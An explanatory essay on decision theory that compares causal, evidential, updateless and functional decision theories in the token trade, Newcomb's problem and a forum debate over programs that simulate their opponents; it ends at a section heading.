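# Choosing the counterfactual when an opponent's behaviour depends on your own policy

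## The games and the decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among possible acts, given its beliefs and goals. Most versions tell the agent to work out what would happen under each option, then take the option with the best expected result. People disagree about how to do the first step in games where the opponent's behaviour comes from the player's own way of deciding. The opponent may be an exact copy of the player, a predictor that simulates the player, or a program with the player's rule written into its code. To score a different way of playing, one can suppose either that the opponent stays as it is or that the opponent would have been different too. The two suppositions can rank the options in opposite orders, and each is supported by a school of decision theory.

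### The token trade

The simplest game of this kind is a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (Soares, 2014) presents the dilemma as a *token trade* between two players, Red and Green. Red starts with a green token and Green with a red one. A token is worth $200 to the player of its own colour and $100 to the other player. Without communicating, each player decides whether to keep their token or give it to an organiser, who passes it to the other player. Both then cash in whatever they hold. Each cell of the table lists your payoff first and your opponent's second.

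| | Opponent gives | Opponent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **You give** | $200, $200 | $0, $300 |
| **You keep** | $300, $0 | $100, $100 |

Keeping gets you $300 rather than $200 if the opponent gives, and $100 rather than nothing if the opponent keeps. Soares makes the same point with an unknown probability *p* that the opponent gives. Giving is worth 200*p* dollars on average, and keeping is worth 300*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* + 100. Keeping is worth $100 more whatever *p* is, so you don't need to estimate *p*. Game theorists say that keeping *dominates* giving.

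Two players who both reason this way get $100 each, though they could have had $200 each. The classic reply is that the rules forbid coordination, and that players who can talk or who expect to meet again do better. Soares finds this reply unsatisfying but doesn't argue much against it. If your opponent is sure to keep, you do better by keeping too.

His real complaint concerns a variant, the *mirror token trade* or mirror game, in which the organiser clones you and has you trade with the clone. A red room and a green room are not quite the same situation, so a careful version uses a deterministic computer program that cannot tell red from green, playing against a second copy of itself. Two copies of a deterministic program produce the same output from the same input, so either both give and get $200 each, or both keep and get $100 each. The outcomes in which one player gets $300 and the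 other gets nothing cannot occur.

The premises of the dominance argument all still hold, even though giving looks obvious when the choice is put like that. The copy is in another room, nothing you do now can affect it, and keeping still gets you $100 more in each column of the table. A defender of dominance can accept that nobody will ever walk away with $300 and still maintain that a player who gives *would have* got $300 by keeping, since the copy was giving anyway.

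A reader commenting on Soares's post proposed crossing out the two impossible cells before comparing options, just as a chess program never evaluates illegal moves. Others replied that someone has to supply a rule for which cells to cross out, and that when the copy is imperfect, a cell may be only improbable. A more serious problem is that a deterministic program has only one output. If the program in fact keeps, then "we both give" is just as impossible as "I keep while my copy gives". Any comparison of options in the mirror game therefore involves imagining something that cannot happen, and the dispute is over which impossible outcome to imagine.

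### Newcomb's problem

The older and more famous puzzle of this type has no second player in the ordinary sense. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had formulated it (*Causal Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast your choice, put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing, and left.

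| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing dominates because taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. But one-boxers usually end up richer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the predictor a record of 99% accuracy. If that figure holds for both kinds of chooser, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Philosophers have never agreed on what to do, and in a 2020 survey of the profession 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

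Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same problem. He restated the dilemma using Newcomb's payoffs. Two prisoners in separate cells may each take a thousand dollars or leave it. Each prisoner also receives a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand, and can do nothing to affect whether that million arrives. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, except that the million arrives if and only if the predictor expects the player to leave the thousand.

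Lewis connects Newcomb's problem to the Prisoner's Dilemma by weakening what counts as a prediction. The prediction can come after the choice, as long as the choice cannot influence it. Nobody has to form a belief about the player either. The million only has to depend on the result of some process, and that result must be able to justify a prediction. The best such process is simulation, in which a replica of the player is put in the same predicament to see whether it takes the thousand. The most readily available replica is another person in that predicament, such as the other prisoner.

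The replica can be a poor one. Lewis averages the player's estimates of how often the process predicts correctly when the player takes the thousand and when the player leaves it. Dominance and expected winnings favour different choices once this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. With prizes of a thousand and a million, the threshold is 0.5005, just above chance.

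The token trade is also a Newcomb problem, with $100 in the transparent box and perhaps $200 in the opaque one, because keeping always adds $100 to your winnings and the opponent's giving always adds $200. Here *r* is one half and the threshold is 75%. An exact copy is well above the threshold, but a stranger in the other room may well fall below it. Lewis grants that the views don't disagree in cases below the threshold, because they all favour keeping.

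In the disputed cases, Lewis sided with dominance. He would take the thousand no matter how reliable the predictor was or how certain he was that the other prisoner would choose as he did. He called the selfish move "ratting" because he thought it rational.

### Acts, policies and counterfactuals

An *act* is what an agent does on one occasion, such as giving a token or taking both boxes. A *policy* is a function from observations to acts, which fixes what the agent does in every situation it might face. In the mirror game the player observes nothing that matters, so a policy is just "give" or "keep". *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the terms for a policy and for a single decision's rule more or less interchangeably, because it only treats problems with one decision. But choosing an act is still different from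 choosing a policy, and the difference can cost an agent money.

*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this literature first appeared, describes a game in which someone flips a coin, shows it to an agent, and offers the agent $10 or $20. The organiser also simulates what the agent would have picked had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two picks differ. An agent that looks only for its best act after seeing heads has to guess what it would have picked after tails. If it guesses $10, its better pick is $10. The same reasoning works after tails, so the agent can settle on $10 both times without making a mistake at either step. An agent that compares whole policies has four to consider. Two pay nothing, always taking $10 pays $10, and always taking $20 pays $20.

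A *counterfactual* is a supposition about what would happen if an agent acted differently or were different. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) range from the Americas never having been colonised to someone moving a box. Decisions depend on everyday counterfactuals like the one about the box. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), Gibbard and Harper build their account of rational choice from sentences of the form "If I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen". An agent needs such sentences because it carries out only one option and has to imagine the others.

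Counterfactuals usually cause no trouble. Soares invites readers to consider shouting "PUPPIES!" at the top of their lungs. They won't do it, but they can easily picture what would happen if they did. But in the mirror game, people can't agree on how to complete the sentence "if I were to give, I would get…" until they settle what the copy would do. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, their theory and causal decision theory both use counterfactuals to guide action, and differ only in which ones they use.

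### What each theory recommends

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Soares motivates the view with a fortune teller who can reliably read people's destinies from their palms. If the palm only reveals the destiny and does not shape it, surgery to alter an unlucky palm is wasted money, and a follower of CDT declines it. By the same reasoning, you keep your token because your copy's choice is not an effect of yours, and you take both boxes because their contents are already fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the principle as a contrast between efficacy and auspiciousness. Giving your token to a twin would be a good sign, but it would not benefit you. Soares, though a critic, describes CDT as the academic standard.

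*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. Giving is good news about what the copy does, and leaving the thousand is good news about the opaque box, so followers of EDT give and one-box. The standard objection uses an imaginary world where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking is harmless. Under EDT in its usual form, people there should not smoke, although abstaining does nothing for their health. The dispute over copies and simulators is mainly between CDT and two younger theories, under which one should also give and one-box.

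*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is the view that an agent should choose the policy that scores best by the beliefs it had before observing anything, counting every place where that policy is computed or predicted. It is "updateless" because the agent keeps to that policy whatever it later observes. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with source code S, and to consider what follows if S returns Y instead of Z on input X. Any program that calls S on X, or calls a logically equivalent subroutine, then receives Y. In the mirror game the copy runs S, and in Newcomb's problem a good enough predictor has worked out what S returns, so a follower of UDT gives the token and takes one box. Dai's first version chose outputs one input at a time. Dai later changed it to choose whole policies, which fixes the failure in the coin example.

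*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is a close relative of UDT. Its followers ask which output of their decision function would have the best results everywhere the function is used. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the player and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but it makes little sense to suppose that one shows 7336 and the other shows something else if both are working. A follower of FDT gives and one-boxes for that reason, but also smokes in the world of the lesion, because a lesion does not model anyone's decision. FDT uses diagrams much like those of CDT, whereas Dai prefers something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities for UDT, but the two theories recommend the same choices in these two games.

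CDT chooses acts and UDT chooses policies, but MacDermott and colleagues show that this difference doesn't explain the whole dispute. In their model of Newcomb's problem, the prediction responds to the player's policy, so a causal theorist who evaluated policies instead of acts would one-box. In the twin game, the same theorist could still keep. You and your twin run identical source code, and there are two ways to imagine having a different policy. If you imagine the code compiling differently only on your machine, your twin carries on as before and keeping is $100 better. If you imagine it compiling differently wherever anyone compiles it, your twin changes with you and giving is $100 better. The payoffs don't determine which to imagine, so the choice also depends on whether you take your opponent's policy to change with yours.

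## An opponent built from a player's own program

In 2014, commenters on *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* argued at length about whether an opponent's policy changes with yours. A user called dankane made most of the case for CDT, and the LessWrong page *All of dankane's Comments + Replies* collects these remarks and the answers to them. Two other users, nshepperd and lackofcheese, made most of the case for UDT. The two sides expressed their disagreement in formulas, and nshepperd eventually accepted the CDT side's payoffs but still rejected its conclusion.

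### The search for a case where CDT wins

dankane held that CDT correctly solves every problem in which other agents cannot "read your mind". By this dankane meant that the situation you face depends directly on which program you are running, and not merely on what the program outputs. Any theory can lose in a world like that, because the world might charge $100 to whoever runs that theory's program.

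The commenter one_forward asked for an example in which an agent that fully understands its situation would do better with CDT than with UDT. A world that gives $1,000 to CDT agents meets this request trivially, so one_forward narrowed the question to worlds that can simulate an agent's choices but have no information about which algorithm produces them. In those worlds, a UDT agent can always make the same choices as a CDT agent, and it chooses differently only when that gives a better result, so it should never do worse.

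dankane at first granted something close to this, provided that the UDT agent starts with correct beliefs about which worlds are likely, and then came back with counterexamples. One was a population of mostly UDT players with a few CDT players among them. Another was a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always gives. Before play, Omega, the infallible predictor of many LessWrong thought experiments, announces that the opponent will do whatever UDT would do on hearing this announcement. According to dankane, a UDT player then gives, while a CDT player works out that the opponent is going to give anyway, and keeps.

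nshepperd replied that the problem was incomplete. A UDT player has to consider what would happen if it kept, and in that case Omega could not truthfully have made the announcement. Nobody had said what Omega would have done instead. dankane filled the gap by changing the opponent into a program that actually works out what UDT would do and then does it.

### How the bot works

dankane wrote Y(X) for what program Y does when it plays against program X. For any program X, the definition of the bot is

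BOT^X(Y) = X(BOT^X)

When BOT^X meets an opponent Y, it does whatever X would do against BOT^X. Suppose that X is UDT. When BOT^UDT starts a game, it discards any information about its opponent, copies its own source code, runs UDT with that copy as the description of UDT's opponent, and returns the answer. It follows the same steps whether the other player follows UDT, follows CDT or always gives, so it always returns the same answer. BOT^X therefore either gives to everyone or keeps against everyone, and only X determines which.

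The bot's definition can refer to the bot itself because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text, which programmers call quining, and X can take that text as its input. However, the calculation may never end. If X decides by running its opponent's program, then X runs the bot, the bot runs X, and so on forever. The bot therefore works only for programs that can reach an answer against it in some other way.

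A CDT program doesn't need to examine its opponent, because keeping dominates. A UDT program has to establish from the bot's code that the bot will run the same calculation that the UDT program is running. dankane allowed that a player with a limited ability to prove things might fail to verify what the bot does, but the rest of the argument assumes that the UDT player succeeds.

nshepperd at first objected that an opponent like this was simply UDT, and that of course UDT gives to itself. But UDT does different things against different opponents, and the bot doesn't. Take a one-line program that always gives. Nothing in it refers to UDT, so a UDT player keeps and collects $300. BOT^UDT also gives to everyone, as the next calculation confirms, and yet a UDT player gives to it. The UDT player treats the two opponents differently even though they behave identically against every program there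 is. What separates them is that one contains the UDT player's own calculation. To dankane, that made BOT^UDT an unconditional giver that was merely "coded in a funny way".

### The payoffs

Let U(X,Y) be the amount that X gets when it plays against Y, and let UDT and CDT each stand for one fixed, deterministic program that follows that theory. The dollar amounts come from the token trade, as dankane did not assign any to the outcomes.

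When a UDT player faces BOT^UDT, both run the calculation "UDT facing BOT^UDT", and the UDT player looks for its best output. Both players either give and get $200 each, or keep and get $100 each, so the output is "give" and UDT gets $200. BOT^UDT also gives against every other player, so a CDT player, who keeps its own token, gets $300 against it.

BOT^CDT runs CDT, which keeps, so the bot keeps against everyone. A CDT player also keeps and gets $100. The bot contains no copy of a UDT player's calculation, so the UDT player's choice doesn't affect what the bot does. The UDT player would get $100 by keeping and nothing by giving, so it keeps too.

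| Player | Against BOT^UDT, which always gives | Against BOT^CDT, which always keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **UDT** | $200 | $100 |
| **CDT** | $300 | $100 |

All four figures are facts about what happens when two programs play each other, so you can find them without the impossible suppositions of the mirror game. The disagreement is over which cells to compare. Within each column, CDT does at least as well as UDT, and in the first column it does $100 better. But along the diagonal, where each program plays its own bot, UDT gets $200 and CDT gets $100.

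### Two inequalities

dankane wrote out the general form of each comparison. The one that favours UDT covers every program X:

U(X, BOT^X) ≤ U(UDT, BOT^UDT)

Substituting X for Y in the bot's definition gives BOT^X(X) = X(BOT^X). The left side is what the bot does against X, and the right side is what X does against the bot. The two players therefore always do the same thing, so X gets either $200 or $100. UDT gets $200, which is the most any program can get from its own bot.

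Randomising doesn't help in the token trade. Suppose X gives with probability *q*, and the bot runs X with a separate random draw. The two can then act differently, and X sometimes gets $300. Its average payoff is 200*q*² + 300*q*(1 − *q*) + 100(1 − *q*)² dollars, which simplifies to 100 + 100*q*. This reaches $200 only if X is certain to give.

The inequality that favours CDT covers every program X and every program Y:

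U(X, BOT^Y) ≤ U(CDT, BOT^Y)

Once Y is fixed, BOT^Y plays the same way against every player, so the dominance argument applies. Keeping is the better reply whatever the bot does, and CDT keeps, so no program does better against the bot than CDT. The same holds if the bot randomises, because it gives with the same probability to every player.

In the first inequality, X appears twice on the left, so changing the player also changes the opponent. This is a *responding-opponent evaluation*, which scores each policy against the opponent that a player with that policy would face. In the second inequality, the opponent is BOT^Y whatever X is. This is a *fixed-opponent evaluation*, which keeps the opponent's behaviour as it is while the player varies. dankane also gave a strict example of each inequality. U(UDT, BOT^UDT) is greater than U(CDT, BOT^CDT), by $200 to $100, and U(CDT, BOT^UDT) is greater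 than U(UDT, BOT^UDT), by $300 to $200.

Both inequalities are true, but neither gives much reason to favour the theory it names. We can add two simple programs, Giver, which always gives, and Keeper, which always keeps. The amounts in bold are what each program gets against its own bot.

| Player | BOT^Giver | BOT^Keeper | BOT^UDT | BOT^CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Giver** | **$200** | $0 | $200 | $0 |
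| **Keeper** | $300 | **$100** | $300 | $100 |
| **UDT** | $300 | $100 | **$200** | $100 |
| **CDT** | $300 | $100 | $300 | **$100** |

Giver does as well against its own bot as UDT does, although it gives its token to every opponent and gets nothing from a keeper. Keeper matches CDT in every column without using any causal reasoning. Any program that gives to its own bot reaches the first maximum, and any program that keeps against all the bots reaches the second, regardless of how it arrives at those choices.

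dankane compared UDT's claim to be unbeatable with a similar claim that one can make for CDT. No program does better against a CDT player than another CDT player does, because CDT keeps and the most anyone can get from a keeper is $100. Few people would take that as proof that CDT plays the mirror game well. dankane thought it was just as weak an argument to say that UDT could not improve on its result against BOT^UDT.

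No program could satisfy both standards. A program gets $200 from its own bot only if it gives to the bot. The bot then gives to everybody, so any program that keeps against it gets $300. A program that reaches the maximum on the diagonal therefore falls $100 short of the maximum in its own column. This conflict comes from the payoffs of the token trade, so a cleverer version of either theory would face it too.

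### Whether the bot would have kept

lackofcheese answered that UDT cannot do better against BOT^UDT than by giving, because if UDT kept, so would the bot. Given that dependency, lackofcheese added, it is wrong to call the bot an unconditional giver. nshepperd had made the same point in fewer words, noting that if UDT keeps here, both players keep.

This reply shows that "give" is the best output for the UDT program. The bot's output and the player's output come from a single calculation, so if it returns "keep", nobody in the game gives. A UDT player therefore can't get $300, though it can get $200. But the reply doesn't show that the UDT program is the best one to bring to the game, which is the claim dankane was attacking.

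The two sides were also using "depends" in different senses. The bot uses no information about its opponent, so its behaviour doesn't depend on who the opponent is, but it does depend on what UDT returns, as a calculator's display depends on the rules of addition. If you replace a UDT player with a CDT player, the bot still gives, whereas if you suppose that UDT itself returns "keep" against this bot, the bot keeps against everyone. dankane was talking about the first change and lackofcheese about the second, and each was right about the one they meant.

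nshepperd had a further argument, which was that CDT has the same trouble with its own bot. CDT keeps against BOT^CDT and gets $100. Had it given, it would have got $200. A UDT player could then have exploited the bot by keeping, but a CDT player has no reason to mind that, since players in a prisoner's dilemma care only about their own winnings. By the same reasoning UDT is right to give to BOT^UDT and accept that a CDT player can walk off with $300.

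That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the bots are a problem only for UDT, but the two cases still differ. In the BOT^UDT column, CDT actually gets more than UDT, whereas in the BOT^CDT column no program gets more than CDT. CDT would get the $200 only if it returned something that it does not return. dankane challenged this supposition. BOT^CDT keeps against every opponent, and CDT cannot cause it to do otherwise. dankane joked that if you may assume something false, you can just as well prove that CDT would get an absurdly large sum by giving.

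The joke rests on the rule of ordinary logic that anything follows from a contradiction. It is a fair challenge to UDT's defenders, who need to explain how to suppose that a fixed calculation gives a different result without supposing everything else as well. But CDT's defenders cannot use the rule to win the argument either, because a deterministic CDT player also has to consider an option that it will never take. It does so by imagining a change to its own output alone. dankane had appealed to such a change earlier in the thread, pointing out that a UDT player who malfunctioned and kept would do better. A fault in one machine is possible and leaves the bot as it was, but that does not settle whether a player who is still deciding should think of its own choice as a fault.

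### Whose program is in the bot

one_forward had asked for a world that does not know which algorithm the player is running, and it isn't obvious that BOT^UDT qualifies. lackofcheese argued that it does not. UDT can map different states of knowledge to different actions, so the bot can only be sure of matching a UDT player if it has access to that player's state of knowledge, and to have that access is to read the player's mind. dankane replied that the player's state of knowledge at the start is part of its program and that the bot already contains it, by coincidence. nshepperd found it hard to see how an opponent with a perfect copy of your mind in its code was not reading your mind.

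dankane then put the point in terms of numbers. A program's source code is a mathematical constant, say 1893463. The opponent in the game is BOT^1893463, and it is the same opponent whoever turns up to play it. It gives to UDT, to CDT and to everything else. Nothing about the game varies with the player's program, which is more than one can say for the mirror game, where replacing the player replaces the opponent.

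This seems right by dankane's own definition of mind reading, since someone could write BOT^1893463 on paper before knowing who would play it, without inspecting the player. But the example is narrow, because in the four-column table UDT falls behind CDT only in the column with UDT's own bot. nshepperd noted that a version of UDT with any other state of knowledge would do just as well as CDT. CDT gets the extra $100 because the CDT player happens not to have the number 1893463, not because of any merit in its way of deciding. nshepperd said the UDT player is worse off because it controls both its own decision and the bot's, and that it is sometimes an advantage not to control what other computations return. dankane disputed how much a change in irrelevant memories could matter, and the argument turned to copies painted in different colours.

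Still, the example refutes the claim that UDT never does worse than CDT in worlds that don't inspect the player. For any particular UDT program, there is a bot that contains it, and a CDT player gets more from that bot than the UDT program does. The claim needs a condition, which dankane supplied. It holds if every "you" in the description of the game still means the player when you imagine another theory in UDT's place, but fails if some of them mean "UDT". dankane made the same observation about a Newcomb's problem in which the contents of the box depend on what UDT would do.

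This was also dankane's main reason for preferring the columns to the diagonal. The game under discussion was a prisoner's dilemma against BOT^UDT, not against a bot made from whoever was playing. Along the diagonal, UDT plays an opponent that always gives and CDT plays an opponent that always keeps, so UDT unsurprisingly ends up with more. Earlier in the thread, dankane had said much the same of the mirror game when comparing CDT with timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of UDT. There, dankane suggested that TDT against a copy of itself and CDT against a copy of itself are different scenarios that perhaps shouldn't be compared.

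A fifth commenter, hairyfigment, thought this sounded like an assertion that dankane's counterfactual was "the right one by definition". dankane replied "Well, yes" and repeated that the game specified BOT^CDT as the opponent. dankane then asked whether it was reasonable to say that CDT could get a result from BOT^CDT that no other program could, just because BOT^CDT happened to contain CDT's code. Any other program that gives to BOT^CDT gets nothing, whereas on nshepperd's supposition CDT would get $200 by giving.

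I think the fairest reading is that the specification settles one question and not the other.

When you are choosing which program to send into a game against a named bot, the name identifies the opponent, and the results to compare are those in its column. A UDT player deciding what to do against BOT^UDT has a different question. It knows from the specification that the opponent will run UDT on a certain input. But the specification doesn't settle whether "suppose I keep" means that UDT returns "keep" on that input, in which case the bot keeps too, or only that this player's token stays where it is. To that extent hairyfigment's complaint is justified, because no description of the actual opponent can determine what to hold fixed in a supposition.

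Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher, drew the same distinction in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). According to Schwarz, a follower of FDT considers what would happen if one option or the other were the right choice *according to FDT*, rather than what would happen if she chose it. His example is a Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where you can see $1,000 in one box and a million in the other. CDT recommends taking both, because you would get $1,001,000. A person who is certain that she follows FDT has to suppose instead that the theory recommends one option or the other, which covers more than her present choice. Against BOT^UDT, supposing "I kept" leads to $300, while supposing "my theory recommended keeping" leads to $100.

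dankane suggested one more consideration that might decide between the two, which is how the player's code came to be in the opponent. Some things merely happen to be simulating your code, and others are simulating it because it is yours. If the bot's author copied the program of whoever was due to play, then a different player would have faced a different bot, and the game is the mirror game under another name. If the author typed in 1893463 for unrelated reasons, then a different player would have faced the same bot. A causal theorist has good reason to care about this history when choosing which program to send. But it makes no difference to the reasoning that Dai proposed for UDT, which applies to any program that runs the player's calculation, however the calculation got there.

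## Holding the opponent fixed

Once the game has started, a causal theorist considers it irrelevant how the opponent came by its program, because nothing the player does now can affect the opponent. Causal decision theory (CDT) therefore holds the opponent's behaviour fixed when comparing the player's options, whether the opponent is a stranger or an exact copy of the player.

### The calculation

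The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several versions of the calculation, which usually agree. The simplest comes from a 1981 paper by David Lewis. You list the ways the world might be in the respects that your act cannot influence. Lewis called these *dependency hypotheses*, because each one also specifies what would result from each act. You give each hypothesis K a probability, work out how good act A would be if K were true, and take the average:

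EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

P is probability, U is the value of an outcome, and Σ is the sum over all the hypotheses. The probability of K is the same whichever act you are evaluating. EDT uses the probability of K *given A* instead.

In the token trade, the opponent either gives (with probability *p*) or keeps. If you hold *p* fixed and change only your own act, you get the expected payoffs in Soares's post, which are 200*p* dollars for giving and 200*p* + 100 dollars for keeping. Keeping is therefore better by $100 whatever *p* is. A follower of EDT instead uses two probabilities, *a* that the opponent gives if you give and *b* that it gives if you keep. The expected gain from giving rather than keeping is then 200(*a* − *b*) − 100 dollars. Against an exact copy, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so giving is better by $100. A causal theorist can accept *a* and *b* as accurate forecasts and still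 deny that they belong in the calculation.

A lot depends on which things the act is taken not to cause. The encyclopedia describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass the exam or fail it. This argument has the same form as the argument for keeping, but it fails because studying affects whether the student passes. The causal theorist therefore has to show that a player's choice doesn't affect the other player's move in the way studying affects an exam result. In the mirror game that seems easy, because no signal passes between the rooms.

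### The link to Nash equilibrium

Game theorists test strategies in the same way. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player could do better by changing strategy while everyone else's stays the same. The only Nash equilibrium of the token trade is for both players to keep. If both give, either could gain $100 by switching alone, so both giving is not an equilibrium, even when the players are exact copies and never switch alone.

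*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) made the link precise for players that are computer programs. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If two programs try to predict each other by running each other's code, they never finish, as with the bots. They also couldn't both predict correctly, because whichever player was about to lose would change its choice.

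Their solution is an *oracle*, an imaginary device that any program can consult. It answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than *p*?", and may answer at random when the probability is exactly *p*. In Matching Pennies, this lets both programs settle on playing heads with 50% probability. Each program's model of the world contains all the players. To evaluate an act, the program replaces its own output with that act and leaves the other players' programs unchanged. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that causal agents built like this always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is some oracle that leads them to play it.

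The proof also works if the players' programs are identical, so two copies of such an agent keep their tokens. This shows that holding the opponent fixed is ordinary game theory, not a special rule that causal theorists devised for Newcomb's problem. The proof is weaker as an argument against UDT, because the agents by definition change the output in one place, while a defender of UDT would change it everywhere the program runs.

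### A defence of taking both boxes

The positive case for CDT is that the other player's state is already settled, so your act can't change it. Nozick illustrated this with a friend who stands behind the opaque box and can see into it. The friend isn't allowed to speak, but you know they would advise you to take both boxes whatever they saw. A friend watching your copy in the other room would likewise want you to keep your token.

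In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that people resist this advice because they have no concrete picture of how the predictor works, and tries to supply one through a series of cases, starting with the smoking lesion. Almost everyone agrees that you should smoke if a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Followers of EDT can agree too, using the *tickle defence*. The lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge. You have already noticed your urge, so smoking gives you no further evidence about your health.

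Neal then considers a case in which everyone has the same desire to smoke and knows the facts, but the lesion makes people more likely to adopt a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Your decision is now your first sign of the lesion. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, though this still does nothing for your health. Neal would smoke, but admits that this is an intuition that a follower of EDT might not share.

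The next case is an *impersonal* Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor makes a single prediction for everybody. It puts a million dollars in every opaque box if most people would take one box, and nothing if most would take two. Suppose you know that 80% of people would make the same choice, but have no idea which choice. If you consider yourself typical, then finding yourself taking one box makes it 80% likely that most people would too. EDT therefore values one box at $800,000 and two boxes at $201,000. But everybody's opaque box has the same contents, so in any actual population two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

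The last step is a predictor who sorts people into categories and knows how each category tends to choose. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor is right 80% of the time. The predictor might use church membership, library records or bowling scores, but you don't know which, or what in your background inclines you one way or the other. Neal argues that if you knew the whole causal story, you would take both boxes, whichever story was correct. So you should also take both boxes when you don't know the story.

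The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, rejects that last inference. He sees nothing wrong with choosing differently before and after you learn the causal story, because they are different problems: your choice is evidence about what is in the box only before you learn it. A person who agrees with Ahmed might pay $500 to learn the story and then take both boxes whatever it turned out to be. Neal thinks it is plainly irrational to pay for information that won't change your final choice. This is another disagreement about dominance, so it gives a committed follower of EDT no new reason to abandon it. But anyone who smokes in the early cases and takes one box in the last has to explain where their reasoning changed.

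These cases are a bigger problem for EDT than for UDT or FDT. A predictor with a list of bowling scores doesn't run anybody's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a follower of FDT smokes because a lesion does not model the decision. For the same reason, they could seemingly take both boxes in the town.

Neal's argument also doesn't cover the mirror game. Neal recommends the selfish move in a prisoner's dilemma between two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who come from the same population. Sue resembles Alice no more than she resembles any other embezzler of that kind, and if organisers pair such people at random, the selfish ones do better on average. This is a good argument about strangers with similar backgrounds, but players facing exact copies aren't paired at random, because each always meets someone who makes the same choice. Neal sets aside computer programs that a predictor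 can duplicate perfectly, and says it isn't clear that the right decision for them is the same as for a human.

### When every choice looks wrong

The token trade is easy for CDT because one option dominates, so the answer is the same whatever you believe about the other player. In other games the answer depends on *p*, and if your opponent is a copy of you, *p* depends on what you expect to do. *A puzzle for causal decision theory* (Schwarz, 2008) gives a small game in which this dependence causes problems for CDT. Each player picks option 1 or option 2, and both always receive the same payoff.

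| | Other picks 1 | Other picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **You pick 1** | 0 | 2 |
| **You pick 2** | 2 | 1 |

Now suppose that the players are perfect duplicates, in duplicate surroundings, in a deterministic universe, and that they know it. They will certainly make the same choice, so they will get 0 each if they pick option 1 and 1 each if they pick option 2. Option 2 looks obviously better. But CDT favours whichever option you don't expect to pick. If you expect to pick option 2, you also expect your duplicate to pick it, so option 1 would get you 2 instead of 1. If you expect to pick option 1, option 2 would get you 2 instead of 0.

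A policy is *ratifiable* if it is still a best choice once you are sure you will follow it and the opponent has adjusted to that. Keeping is ratifiable in the token trade, but neither option is ratifiable here.

Schwarz would like to reach option 2 by causal reasoning but can't see how. To suppose that you had picked option 1, you imagine a tiny miracle in your own brain, and there is no reason to imagine a matching miracle in your duplicate's. So you would have got a payoff of 2 if you had picked option 1, even though it is certain that you never will get it. Schwarz wonders whether you can justify a move by an outcome that you are certain won't happen, and finds the case for option 2 here stronger than the case for one-boxing with a perfect predictor.

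The usual way out of such a loop is to randomise. Let *q* be the chance that the other player picks option 1. Option 1 is then worth 2(1 − *q*) to you, and option 2 is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. The two are equal when *q* is one third. If both players pick option 1 with probability one third, neither has a reason to change, and each gets 4/3 on average. This is also the best that two players can do if they use the same probability and randomise independently. A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested a 50/50 mix, which gives each player only 1.25 on average.

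But as the same commenter pointed out, deterministic duplicates can't mix in this way. If you toss a coin, your duplicate tosses an identical coin in an identical room, and both land the same way. With matched draws, the one-third mix produces a double option 1 a third of the time and a double option 2 otherwise, so it is worth 2/3 on average, less than picking option 2. Randomising doesn't end the loop either, because once you have seen your coin, you know how your duplicate's landed, and the other option looks better again. Schwarz's duplicates lack the oracle that Fallenstein and colleagues describe, which would solve the problem because two identical programs that send it the same query get independent answers.

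Neal examines a case in which indecision makes a player's choice random. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, you can take one box and get $75 for certain, or take two boxes and get $175 if the predictor expected you to take one but lose $25 if it expected you to take two. (The amounts include a side bet that the prediction is wrong.) The more you lean towards one box, the more likely it seems that the predictor expected that, and the better two boxes look. Neal imagines a button that switches your provisional choice and a clock that stops at a moment you can't foresee. You keep pressing the button, so your final choice is in effect random, with equal chances of one box or two. That may be acceptable for an ordinary player, but duplicates would press their buttons at the same instants.

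### Committing before the opponent exists

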